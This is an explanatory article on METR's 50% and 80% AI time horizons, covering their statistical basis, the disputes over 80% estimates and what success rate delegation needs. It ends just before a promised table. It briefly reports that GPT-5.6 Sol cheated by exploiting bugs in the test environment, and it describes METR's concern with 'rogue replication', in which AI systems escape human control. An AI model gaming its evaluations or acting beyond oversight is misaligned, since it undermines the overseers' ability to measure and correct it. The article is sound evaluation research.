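# METR's 50% and 80% time horizons: which reliability level should drive AI forecasts

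## How METR measures the two horizons and what it found

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do on a computer and whether they might take actions no human intended. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give it access to their models for this work. It is best known for a chart of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It also publishes the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Forecasters extrapolate these numbers to estimate when AI will take over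 software engineering or AI research, so their choice of horizon matters a good deal.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon, which uses human working time as the unit for comparing AI models. Ordinary benchmarks could not put GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on one scale, because models saturate them faster and faster and scores on different benchmarks have no common unit.

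### What counts as the length of a task

The original suite had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks that take people one to 30 seconds. They gave models from before 2023 some tasks they could complete.

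One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, with the goal of making it thirty times faster. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take around one hour.

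To time the tasks, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. METR had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

On HCAST and RE-Bench, baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, about half. Dropping the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for them raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

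The baseliners also had no prior context on each task, and they got roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, though it might take the person who would otherwise do the job only 20 minutes.

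The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. People often misread them as the length of time an AI can work on its own, a reading that METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explicitly rejects. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Similarly, running unattended all night doesn't give a model an eight-hour horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem.

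### From pass and fail to two horizons

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and scored every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a natural pass mark. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the mark at human performance, which for RE-Bench was the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. It also gave less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family could dominate the results.

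Then, for each model separately, METR fitted a success curve, which gives the chance of success at every task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task length, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. METR fits the other two quantities, h and β, to the model's passes and failures.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.8, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a bit over 40%.

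To get the 80% horizon, turn the formula round. The logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals β(ln h − ln t). An 80% chance is odds of four to one, so at the 80% horizon ln 4 = β(ln h − ln t80), and therefore:

t80 = h · exp(−ln 4/β)

METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, rather than finding the 80% horizon by looking for the task length at which a model actually succeeds in four runs out of five. The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the curve's slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.77 it is about a sixth.

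GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's original suite gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that relays figures from METR's report on the model. The ratio is about 5.5, whose natural logarithm is 1.70. Dividing ln 4, which is 1.39, by 1.70 gives a slope of about 0.8. With the slope in hand, the same curve yields a horizon for any success rate at all:

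| Success rate | Odds of success | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Task length for GPT-5 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 2 h 17 min | METR's figure |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 5.5 | 25 min | METR's figure |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 15 | about 9 min | extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 280 | about 30 sec | extrapolation |

At 50%, GPT-5 is comfortably past the one-hour line where standalone projects begin. At 80% it is nowhere near it.

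The 90% and 99% rows are calculated from the curve. The 99% row deserves very little trust because METR's single-step tasks stop at 30 seconds and the HCAST tasks start at one minute, and Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump between the two groups, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce. The 80% row is also questionable, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

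A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that a model completes half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it has an even chance on each of them. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Much of its unreliability at that length therefore came from differences between tasks, rather than between repeated attempts at the same task.

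### The trend at 50% and at 80%

Kwa and colleagues fitted curves for 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and plotted the horizons against release dates. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a revision of the paper, was 110 minutes. Over the period, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

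METR then repeated the analysis at an 80% success rate to see whether the choice of rate had affected the trend. It found no detectable effect, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days. But models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Under the formula, if the slope β stays about the same from one model to the next, so does the ratio between the two horizons, and their doubling times should agree. The match between 207 and 204 days therefore shows that, up to early 2025, newer models had success curves about as steep as those of older ones, but shifted towards longer tasks. GPT-5 kept to this pattern, since by tdo's figures it raised the 50% record from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% record from 20 minutes to 25, both gains of about a quarter.

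Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one model's horizon because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth rate will barely change. They also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which covers features of real work such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

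### Why METR leads with 50%

METR chose 50% partly because it adapted its method from item response theory, the branch of psychology that places people and test questions on a common scale. The standard practice there is to place a person at the difficulty where they have an even chance of answering correctly. Using 50% also has a statistical advantage, because the 50% horizon is h itself, while any other horizon depends on both h and the slope and is affected by errors in both.

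METR's published reasons for its choice of reliability levels mostly concern why it does not go above 80%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon reliably would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred has a faulty scorer, a flawless model scores 99%. Kwa and colleagues likewise say they could not measure a 95% horizon with confidence on so small a dataset.

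The horizon is proportionally more sensitive to the slope at higher reliability levels. If GPT-5's 50% horizon is held fixed and its slope varies from 0.7 to 0.95, the 80% horizon ranges from 19 to 32 minutes, which is tolerable, but the 99% horizon ranges from 12 to 65 seconds.

METR also argues that little is lost by staying at 50%. The trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though nobody has measured this. The argument also covers only how fast the horizon grows, which doesn't tell someone how long a task they can hand to a model today.

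METR worries about dangerous capabilities, and a 50% success rate may be enough to make a capability dangerous, since an attacker who fails half the time is still a problem. Kwa and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks "even at 50% reliability" would transform society or make catastrophic harm possible.

### The measurements in 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but people had completed and timed only five of the 31. The lengths of the rest were estimates.

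When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes (the earlier 137, recomputed) to 214, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480. If its slope stayed at 0.8, its 80% horizon would have risen from 25 minutes to about 39, even though the model was the same. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. With lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, the trend steepened, and the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the original suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages very steep curves, so the January figures are not quite final.

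Models soon neared the limit of what the new suite could measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite was nearly saturated and had so few very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite.

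A month later METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment so often that its horizon depended heavily on how those runs were counted.

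On November 20, 2026, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks by updating its chart with tasks much longer than any it had before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also presented new evidence on the abilities that matter for automating AI research. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (around 110 days), roughly half the doubling time in the original paper.

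Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the working-week figure or an 80% horizon on the new tasks for any model. This is a serious omission because, with a slope like GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of a little over seven hours. The same model's horizon could therefore be a working week or about a working day, depending on the success rate. The human times are also less certain than before, because most of the new ones are estimates.

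The update also included a few tasks that require judgment and have no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz described such tasks as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and METR doesn't yet have enough of them to predict how fast models will improve.

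## Whether the data can support an 80% figure

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% horizon was originally "kind of an afterthought/robustness check." Readers have come to treat it as a measurement in its own right, but Kwa doubts that it is reliable enough for that.

The success curve's two parameters have to fit everything from one-second tasks to 30-hour ones, so the part of the curve near 80% can't move independently of the part near 20%. If a new model does better on tasks that its predecessor usually failed and equally well on the rest, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can go down. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

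METR's data cannot support a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and METR's revised suite has 228 tasks in total. The estimate is plausible because a model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty.

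An 80% success rate is easier to measure, though still not easy. Fifty unrelated tasks of similar length would measure a rate near 80% to within about 11 percentage points. If the curve relating success rate to task length is as steep as GPT-5's, that margin corresponds to 80% horizons from half to three times the estimate. METR instead fits the curve to tasks of every length, so its 80% figure depends on the curve having the right shape.

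### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed the problem clearly. When METR added it to the chart in December 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, even though its 50% horizon was under three hours. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, while the usual ratio was four to six. METR attributed the gap to a flatter success curve, which it said resulted from Opus 4.5's advantage on longer tasks.

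After METR revised its task suite, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. The announcement included no 80% figure, but Kwa gave one of 42 minutes in a comment on Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), with an "I think" about whether the data point was Opus 4.5. If it was, the same model's 80% horizon rose by more than half, far more than its 50% horizon.

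In March 2026 Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested how much such results depend on the method. In his note for METR, he attributes much of the flatness to the easiest tasks. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model achieves 90%, the fitting procedure penalizes the mismatch heavily, and flattening the whole curve can reduce that penalty. The flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. There are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

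Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now did at least as well on every task. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

Barry also fitted 11 alternatives to METR's curve, including one that never predicts more than 99.5% success and several that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. So METR's method probably overstates the gap between the two horizons.

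Barry compared curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and forecasting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no separate information about any particular model. Models may well differ in slope, but METR's tasks don't measure the differences well enough for fitting a separate slope to each model to improve the predictions. The common slope gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, while its own slope gives about 1 hour 10 minutes.

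Errors in the task lengths flatten the curves further. Barry estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The regularization mistake that METR fixed that month had also pushed 80% horizons down. But when Barry dropped the tasks whose text is public, 80% horizons fell for most of the recent models.

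Drew Nguyen and William Fithian kept the common slope but related task length to difficulty with a spline (a smooth curve joined from several pieces) shared by all models, instead of a straight line. They scored the resulting horizons on held-out tasks. At the 80% level, the score penalizes a failure on a task shorter than the predicted horizon four times as heavily as a success on a longer one. Their estimates scored better than the straight-line version at both 50% and 80%, but most of the gain came from older models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two fits nearly coincide, so the spline doesn't overturn METR's recent 80% figures.

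The 80% trend of 2025 is harder to interpret because difficulty is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found. In that range, a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. METR's 80% horizons for that year's leading models ran from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, almost entirely within that range, while their 50% horizons were already above it.

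### An average task or a random one

Jonas Moss raised a different objection, that "80% success on one-hour tasks" has two meanings. METR's formula uses only a task's length. Moss fitted an item response model in which difficulty rises with length but also varies randomly between tasks, so two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly drawn tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty. On a task easier by two units of log-odds, its chance rises 17 points to 97%, and on one harder by the same amount, it falls 45 points to 35%. The average over the three tasks is about 71%, so the marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than the typical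 one. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the two horizons are the same.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because people don't know in advance whether a task they hand over is unusually hard. By that measure, Moss argued, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

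The definition also changes when AI is projected to reach one-month tasks. Moss's linear trend is ordinary exponential growth, and the quadratic trend is superexponential. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Horizon | Linear trend | Quadratic trend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) |
| Typical 80% | February 2029 (July 2028 to October 2029) | February 2028 (May 2027 to February 2029) |
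| Marginal 80% | October 2030 (December 2029 to October 2031) | January 2029 (December 2027 to August 2030) |

Going from typical to marginal adds 11 months to timelines on the quadratic trend and 20 months on the linear trend. Moss found that the two trends fit the past about equally well. Moss writes in the summary that the effect is no more than about a year, but that is true only for the quadratic trend.

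Kwa replied that Moss had misdescribed METR's method. METR fits the curve to all runs on all tasks, rather than working out an average difficulty for each length, so failures on unusually hard tasks flatten the curve. Kwa therefore considers METR's 80% horizon closer to marginal than to typical, and expects that better data on task lengths would raise it. Barry agreed, and had built a separate Bayesian model that calculates the marginal horizon explicitly. On the original suite, its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, though mostly within the margin of error.

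Moss and Barry both tried to calculate the marginal horizon, and their results fell on opposite sides of METR's figure. For the model that Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss got a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry guessed that Moss's model treats errors in the time estimates as real differences in difficulty. If a researcher guesses one hour for a task that really takes four, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model widens its spread of difficulty to fit it. Barry handled timed and estimated tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate the horizon.

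Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR computes the typical horizon, but didn't accept that METR computes the marginal one either, since that requires averaging over the spread of difficulty. Moss suspected that METR's number was "something else entirely". Moss agreed that a proper estimate has to model the uncertainty in human times, but added that the public data, with one time per task, are so limited that the answer would mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions, and that this is true of 80% horizons generally. Moss's and Barry's marginal estimates differed at least tenfold, and the gap wasn't fully explained because Barry hadn't yet written up the rival model.

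Barry's later tests support Kwa's position. One of the alternative curves smooths a model's success rate over tasks of similar length, easy and hard together, which is close to the marginal definition. For Opus 4.6, it gave an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as METR's curve did. That result would be hard to reconcile with a true marginal horizon of a few minutes.

### Reading the curve as a rate of failure

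In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation for why success rates fall as tasks get longer. He suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of task length, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This is a constant-hazard model, where "hazard" is the statistical term for the chance of failing at a given moment, having survived until then. The hazard would be constant if a long task were a chain of small steps and failure at any step could make the whole attempt fail.

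Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon is a half-life, and the chance of success at length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/t50. Setting that equal to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives:

t80/t50 = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 and judged the difference to be within the noise. Later models' ratios are further from a third. The Opus 4.6 row uses the 80% horizon that Barry's figures imply.

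| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5, original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 | 1 h 43 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

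All five measured ratios fall below one third. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a second parameter, k, that lets the hazard change during the task. A k of 1 gives Ord's original constant-hazard model. A k below 1 means that the hazard falls, so an AI that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the rest. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9.

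On a Weibull curve, the ratio becomes 0.32 raised to the power 1/k. With k between 0.6 and 0.9, the 80% horizon is 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a span that includes METR's usual range. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, and Hamilton found that their horizons nearly coincide from 20% to 80% success. Above 80%, they diverge quickly. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure, and the data don't favor either. The choice between the two curves therefore matters little at 80% but a great deal at 99%.

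A wide gap between the horizons is not necessarily a defect. Hamilton's k for the human baseliners was 0.37, which would make their 80% horizon about 1/21 of their 50% horizon, a wider gap than Opus 4.5 has ever had. For a given 50% horizon, a low k means more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones.

Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate resembled those for other models. The change of task suite may partly explain the resemblance. The original suite's 27-minute horizon implies a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton had rerun the analysis after METR released its new data, and the 42-minute horizon in that data implies a more typical k of about 0.56.

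The hazard may not actually fall during a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, looks like a falling hazard when pooled. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such a mixture can produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, meaning any curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Constant, falling and rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve, so the ratios in the table can't be used to distinguish them.

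Repeated runs of the same tasks can support an 80% figure under some assumptions. If each task has a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing at any moment, given no failure so far, stays the same, then succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The curve for two successes out of two then matches the ordinary curve shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. The shift is larger if the hazard falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

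Zhao applied this to METR's public records in November 2026 and found no model for which the shift was clearly more than one doubling. It was clearly less for the five strongest models on the original suite, which is evidence against Ord's revised view. The result is less secure on the revised suite, where it disappears for all ten leading models if only tasks with human timings are counted. It also depends on the spread of difficulty being the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. A small shift could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time does. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test models on the same task at several lengths, and METR's suite has no such tasks.

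The repeated runs reveal more about what an 80% success rate consists of. Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent draws from the fitted curve. Zhao also cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which measured the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If a model had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, it would be about five to eight times shorter, for slopes between 0.8 and 1. So at its 80% horizon, a model is closer to doing four tasks in five dependably and probably failing the fifth again on a second try than to running a 20% risk of failure on each task.

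## What success rate useful delegation needs

Many critics of METR's chart argue that people can't rely on an AI that fails half the time, so the 50% horizon overstates how much work they can hand over. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025), of the research organization Epoch AI, asked why people still wrote their own emails if the best AI could do hour-long tasks. Ho's answer is partly that real tasks "often require success rates to be 95% or higher". Requiring a 99% success rate cut the best model's horizon at the time from an hour to less than a minute. Ho admits that the right success rate is unclear, which weakens the argument, and gives more weight to another explanation, the narrow range of METR's tasks.

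Kwa, too, has said that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that even the 80% figures "risk being overinterpreted", because a single mistake often has serious consequences in real work but rarely does in METR's tasks.

Some people want METR to measure a 99.9% horizon because research consists of long chains of dependent steps. If nobody notices mistakes before the end, an agent with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps completes all ten only 11% of the time. That rises to 90% if the agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and to 99% if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. But mistakes can be fixed along the way. Few people type a thousand keys without an error, yet they write long documents because they correct typos as they go. METR scores a run only when it ends, so its success rates already include an AI's recovery from its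 own mistakes. Multiplying those rates makes sense only for a series of separate tasks whose results nobody checks in between.

### What a failure costs

The success rate that delegation needs depends mostly on the consequences of a failure. Suppose an engineer can do a task by hand in four hours or give it to an AI. Checking the AI's work takes 30 minutes and always reveals a failure, after which the engineer does the task by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability p, delegating takes 0.5 + 4(1 − p) hours of the engineer's time on average. That is less than four hours whenever p is above 12.5%, which is the checking time divided by the time to do the task by hand.

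If the engineer doesn't check the work, and each failure takes 40 hours to fix later, delegating takes 40(1 − p) hours on average. It therefore saves time only if p is above 90%.

In practice, reviewers miss some failures. If the 30-minute check misses one failure in ten, the average failure adds 7.6 hours of work (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40), and the break-even success rate rises from 12.5% to 54%.

| How the engineer handles the AI's work | Break-even success rate | 50% horizon the AI needs |
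|---|---|---|
| 30-minute check that catches every failure | 12.5% | about 22 min |
| Two-hour check that catches every failure | 50% | 4 h |
| 30-minute check that misses one failure in ten | 54% | just under 5 h |
| No check | 90% | about 60 h |

The last column assumes a success curve as steep as GPT-5's. The horizon a model needs for this task to be worth delegating varies more than 160-fold depending on how the engineer checks the result. By comparison, a model's 50% horizon is usually four to six times its 80% horizon.

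Breaking even is a low standard. With the reliable 30-minute check, delegating saves 1.5 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. The example also ignores the price of running the AI.

The success rate in these calculations has to be the rate at which a careful reviewer would accept the work, but benchmarks usually apply an easier standard. METR (2025) took 18 issues from two open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and scored AI agents' solutions with both automatic tests and manual review. METR now lists this difference in scoring among its reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job, since performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole.

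### Whether retries help

A common reply to the critics is that an AI can try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance, produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

The attempts aren't independent, though. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third, so retrying can't raise its success rate on these tasks above about 67%. If it has a 50% chance per attempt on the remaining third, three attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%.

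Retries also take reviewer time. In the four-hour example, if the engineer checks each attempt and does the task by hand after three failures, independent attempts would cut the engineer's average time per task from 2 hours 30 minutes to about 1 hour 22 minutes. With GPT-5's pattern of thirds, the average falls only to about 2 hours 27 minutes. The engineer spends most of the extra checking time on tasks that the model would never solve.

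Retries work better where a computer can check the results, though the 67% ceiling remains. Learning which tasks a model always solves, and delegating only those, would help more.

### When one success is enough

A low success rate matters less to someone who can discard the failures. In mathematics, one correct proof settles a question however many attempts failed before it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated results, with computer-checkable formal versions of many proofs. The results still needed checking. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others.

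Similar reasoning applies to many dangerous capabilities. An attacker who has a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 65% of the time. Variation in a model's success rate between tasks is a problem for an employer who needs particular jobs done, but it can help an attacker, who can look for a target on which the model always succeeds. Even a 50% horizon may be too strict a measure for this kind of risk.

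However, the argument doesn't cover every danger. METR concentrates on AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and on "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain resources and keep themselves running outside human control. A rogue system might get only one chance if a failed attempt alerts the people who could shut it down.

Speeding up research is closer to ordinary delegation. Many machine learning experiments fail anyway, and researchers can run them in a sandbox with a fixed budget, so a failure usually does little damage. But if a breakthrough requires four new ideas, each building on the last, an undetected error in the first can waste all the work that follows.

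### Comparing AI with people

People also fail more often on long tasks, so perhaps no single success rate is right for tasks of every length. METR's human baseliners completed nearly all the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to their attempts gives them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and an 80% horizon of about eight minutes. GPT-5's horizons are longer at both levels, at 137 and 25 minutes. If the curve holds for much longer tasks, people would complete about 3% of month-long ones, so it would be odd to say an AI falls short of human ability until it completes 50% or 80% of them.

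An alternative is to find the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. On shorter tasks the AI is more reliable, and on longer ones people are. Setting METR's formula for the AI equal to the same formula for people gives:

ln t = (β_AI ln h_AI − β_people ln h_people)/(β_AI − β_people)

GPT-5's slope is about 0.84 and the baseliners' is about 0.56, so the curves cross at roughly four and a half hours. On tasks shorter than that, GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners. AI progress was also faster by this measure, with the horizon doubling every 1.9 months rather than every seven.

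The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the crossing point grows without limit as that difference approaches zero. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was within about 5% of the baseliners', which put its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. That figure is meaningless as a task length and shows only that the model beat METR's baseliners at every length METR tested.

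The baseliners were not a demanding standard either. Ho points out that many failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored, or had reason to give up early and move on to better-paying tasks. On the curve, they have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, Opus 4.5's crossing point drops to about 36 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. Comparing AI with people is sensible, but this measure is not yet usable, because it can fall from 845,000 years to 36 minutes when people do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

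The comparison also only slightly changes the success rate that delegation needs. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example makes an unnoticed 40-hour mistake on 5% of tasks. Doing the work by hand then takes six hours on average, including time lost to mistakes, and the break-even success rate for unchecked AI work falls from 90% to 85%.

### How agents do in real use

People already delegate tasks that an AI may well fail. OpenAI estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of Codex, its coding agent, gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. About a quarter had delegated work of more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model estimated these lengths from a small sample of users, and the figures don't measure how often the agent succeeded.

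Better evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which covers the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

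The table below gives rough in-house horizons, calculated from these figures by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points.

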